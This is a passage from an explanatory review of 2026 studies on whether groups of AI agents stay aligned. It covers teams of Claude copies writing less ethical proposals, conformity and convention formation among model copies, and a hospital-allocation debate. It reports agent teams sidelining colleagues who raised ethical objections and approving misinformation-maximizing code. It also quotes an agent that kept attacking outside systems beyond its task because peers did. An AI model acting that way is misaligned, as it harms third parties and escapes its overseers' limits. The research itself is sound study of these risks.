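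When the agents do cooperate, the outcome again depends on how their utilities are aggregated. Suppose they are all perfectly aligned and capable, and they maximize the sum of their own utilities. Then no other outcome is better for one principal without being worse for another, but the principals' total utility may still be below its maximum. If Alice's agent uses a scale three times as large as hers, the group gives her three times the weight. Her agent is still perfectly aligned, because changing the scale doesn't change its preferences. Alignment therefore doesn't determine the weights, and neither does Harsanyi's theorem.

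### Organizations made from a single model

A team of copies working for one client should be an easier case, since it has no conflicting principals. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic compared single agents with such teams on 12 tasks. They use "aligned" to mean following Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave.

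In ten of the tasks, the agents act as consultants who write a business proposal. Each task is based on an enforcement action by a US federal agency, usually against a company. In one task, a bank wants to earn more from lending and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poor or belong to minorities.

In the team version, the agents have roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern. They email each other, and a communication director writes the proposal. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and has to imagine the discussion. Seven language models then grade each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from the constitution.

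With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the teams. Part of this gap was because single agents refused more often and refusals got nearly full marks. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. The teams did better on average at meeting the client's business goals.

For the bank, one agent working alone refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested more responsible lending instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed focusing on zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, encouraging customers to refinance, and keeping records to defend these practices to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

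To check that the graders weren't just rewarding cautious language, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. They told the raters to judge what each proposal would do if someone carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams averaged 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how closely different raters would have agreed.

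In the other two tasks, the agents write software. One program recommends news articles and is meant to attract as many views as possible, but false stories tend to get more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. On average, the teams' programs recommended more misinformation and missed more sepsis cases.

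### Divided tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main causes. The first was that dividing up a task left many agents without a view of the whole task. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those doing financial projections or web searches mostly didn't. Agents working alone had to consider the entire plan, and they always discussed its ethics.

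In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the documentation that the program should minimize misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Of the 50 articles this program recommended, 88% were false, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. This may have been a bug. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of skill can also lead to misaligned results.

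The second cause was that objections had little effect. When some consultants raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and then stopped including those consultants in the discussion. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One agent had written a fairly balanced ranking algorithm but still approved a colleague's script that maximized misinformation.

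Neither cause is a conflict between preferences of the kind that troubles Arrow or Harsanyi. The copies shared a goal and never voted on the proposal. However, the way a team makes decisions does affect how often it refuses. Suppose each of five agents would refuse a request 30% of the time, independently of the others:

| Who can stop the work | Chance that the team refuses |
|---|---|
| Any one agent | 83% |
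| Only all five together | 0.2% |

The consultancy teams were closer to the second row, because when some agents objected, the others carried on without them. Giving every agent a veto would make the teams refuse more requests, including harmless ones. But refusals account for only about 22% of the 2.92-point gap, so a veto would have to improve the proposals to close the rest.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines causes and remedies in settings where Shen and colleagues had found a gap. It concludes that teams can behave like an aligned single agent if their members know the whole system's safety goals and have the authority to pursue them. This fits the transcripts, where some agents didn't see the problem and others saw it but couldn't stop the work.

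Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancy teams of 3 to 16 agents, and the gap didn't depend strongly on a team's size, its hierarchy or its rules about who could email whom.

The choice of model mattered a great deal. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in two of the three settings (ethics scores here run from 0 to 1):

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
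| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap between them remained. Using a better-aligned model may therefore improve a team's alignment without closing that gap.

The two OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send its emails or format them correctly. The OpenAI models may also have had different training goals, since Anthropic wrote the constitution for its own models. Shen and colleagues also graded the two models against OpenAI's published specification and found differences in only some scenarios.

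Newer models have replaced all of these, so the numbers show that a gap can occur but not how large it is now. The gap also appears outside Anthropic's models. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of hazardous tasks when working alone and 61.2% when working under a more permissive model.

### Following the majority

Copies of a model can also influence one another without dividing up work. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 copies, each holding one of two opinions. At each step, one copy saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which opinion to support. It had no memory of earlier steps, and none of the copies gave reasons. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Most were political, but a few were harmless, such as tea versus coffee.

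"Aligned" here means holding the opinion that the model leans toward by default, whether or not anyone intended that leaning. One of the pairs of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of Gemma 3 27B copies that started evenly split consistently moved toward the first. When 90% of the copies started with the second, almost every group stayed with it. When 70% did, some groups moved toward the first and others toward the second.

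This didn't happen in every case. Gemma always returned to favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels, no matter how many copies started with the opposite view. Llama 3.1 8B always returned to its preferred opinion about gender.

One formula describes nearly all of these choices. Let m be the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability that a copy chooses the first opinion is

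P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning toward the first opinion. With β = 2, for example, the formula gives these chances of choosing the preferred opinion:

| Leaning (h) | If the group is evenly split | If only 5% of the group holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 4% |
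| 0.4 | 83% | 12% |

If 5% of the group holds the preferred opinion, only 4% would choose it with the weaker leaning, so it can't spread. With the stronger leaning, 12% would choose it, so it gains support and eventually takes over.

A group can get stuck only if β is above 1 and the leaning, in either direction, is weaker than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this limit is about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues then started groups with 95% of copies on the disfavored side, and the limit correctly separated those that stayed from those that recovered.

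A group gets stuck in this way only if its answers start out lopsided. A temporary influx of agents that never change their answer can create this imbalance, and the group may stay stuck after they leave.

The problem here is that the copies in each group change their answers to match each other. If 50 copies instead chose independently, each with a 60% chance of picking the preferred opinion, and then took a vote, that opinion would win about 90% of the time. Combining preferences doesn't cause the problem, since majority voting between two options meets all of Arrow's conditions and the copies in each group have the same leaning anyway.

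There is some evidence of agents following one another outside simulations. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of the agents involved in a hacking incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agent recognized that attacking outside systems went beyond its task but continued, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

### Larger groups can settle on a different answer

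*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that gain from agreeing, regardless of what they agree on. The agents meet in random pairs, and each says one of two words. Each agent gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. It remembers its last five meetings and tries to earn as many points as possible. Nobody tells the agents to settle on one word as a group, but they almost always do.

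An agent's memory can be in only 1,365 states. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every state, and used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size. They tested four models on 11 pairs of words and counted a group as misaligned if its bias differed from the bias of an agent with no memories.

Groups could strengthen an agent's bias, create a bias where there was none, or reverse one. Llama 3.1 70B on its own is biased toward "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o on its own is neutral between "White" and "African". In one set of simulations, the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew.

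In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide which word the group settles on. In a large group, these average out, and the result depends on how the model reacts to its memories. If an agent is slightly more likely to repeat one word after seeing it than the other, that word can win every time. A test of a single agent with no memories would miss this. The four models had almost the same initial tendencies on the pair "her" and "his", but two settled on "her" and two on "his".

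The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. A test on a small group can therefore miss a bias that appears in a larger one.

As in the conformity study, there are only two options, so Condorcet cycles can't arise. The agents' goals don't conflict either, since both agents in a pair gain when their words match. When a group settles on an unexpected word, every agent still gets its points. A biased convention could harm people outside the group, but the experiment didn't measure this.

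### A debate between agents with different values

Agents may also make better decisions by interacting than they would alone. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents debate how to divide scarce hospital resources, including three intensive-care beds and two ventilators, among eight patients. One agent could consult documents on an ethical view, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's concern for whoever is worst off. The other either had no such guidance or was instructed to favor some demographic groups over patients with greater clinical need.

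The researchers ran 600 three-round debates covering six ethical views. They report that in several cases neither agent's first proposal was ethically adequate, but the joint result met fairness criteria that neither would have met alone. In their account, one agent objected to a lack of nursing care in the other's plan, the other objected to a denial of intensive care, and both plans improved.

The published averages don't test this claim directly, because they score each agent's final proposal separately. They include neither a joint allocation nor an agent working alone. For the agent with documents on Rawls, the relevant measure is the share of needs met for the worst-off patient:

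| Partner | Score of the agent guided by Rawls | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical guidance | 0.668 | 0.371 |
| Told to favor some groups | 0.593 | 0.061 |

The guided agent's own proposals were worse for the worst-off patient when its partner was biased. Chaki and colleagues interpret this as a compromise the agent made while trying to correct its partner's unfairness. Even so, the biased partner's final proposals left the worst-off patient with almost nothing.

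Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the situation in the theorems, because the agents have different values and many possible allocations to choose from. Chaki and colleagues use Arrow's theorem to explain why no debate can guarantee a fair result. The theorem applies to any fixed rule that combines the two agents' rankings of allocations, but fairness to patients is not one of its conditions, and the debates didn't produce a group ranking. The biased agent's instructions are a simpler explanation for its low scores.

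### Whether the agents were aligned to begin with

Großmann objects that several of these studies, including those on AI organizations and conformity, use different notions of alignment, and that none of them shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. He still concludes that alignment doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups.

The first part of the objection matters most for the studies of conformity and group size, which compare a group with its members' own habits. A group that moves away from a model's default opinion might be moving toward what people want. Großmann argues elsewhere in the paper that we should judge alignment against a target fixed in advance, because otherwise we can call almost any bad outcome misaligned in hindsight. Shen and colleagues come closest to this standard, since Anthropic had published the constitution and used it in training.

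None of the agents was perfectly aligned. When Opus 4.1 worked alone and didn't refuse, its proposals averaged 5.75 out of 7 for ethics. In the hospital study, agents with documents on utilitarianism scored lower on the utilitarian measure than agents with documents on helping the disadvantaged.

This doesn't undermine the comparison between single agents and teams, because both used the same model. If single agents score 5.75 and teams score 2.27 points less, working in a team made the difference, whatever the model's initial faults. But the gap might shrink or disappear as the agents get closer to perfect alignment. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest this happens on some tasks but not others.

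The prisoner's dilemma shows, without an experiment, that perfectly aligning each agent isn't enough to align the group when the agents serve different people and can't make binding agreements.

Even perfectly aligned agents with a single principal can fail as a group. Suppose Ann asks two agents that can't communicate to make sure that exactly one cake arrives for a party. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to order, she gets exactly one cake only half the time. Both agents want what she wants, and a single message between them would solve the problem. If we defined perfect alignment to include always coordinating well with others, perfectly aligned agents would form an aligned group by definition.

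Großmann also cites a 2026 paper by Bajaj and colleagues, who found that changing the order in which agents interact can substantially change a group's decision, even with identical models and prompts. This resembles the way a committee chair can change an outcome by choosing the order of votes. But the order could matter either because the agents' preferences form a cycle or because later agents copy earlier ones. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by recording each agent's ranking of three or more options before the discussion and checking whether those rankings produce a cycle.
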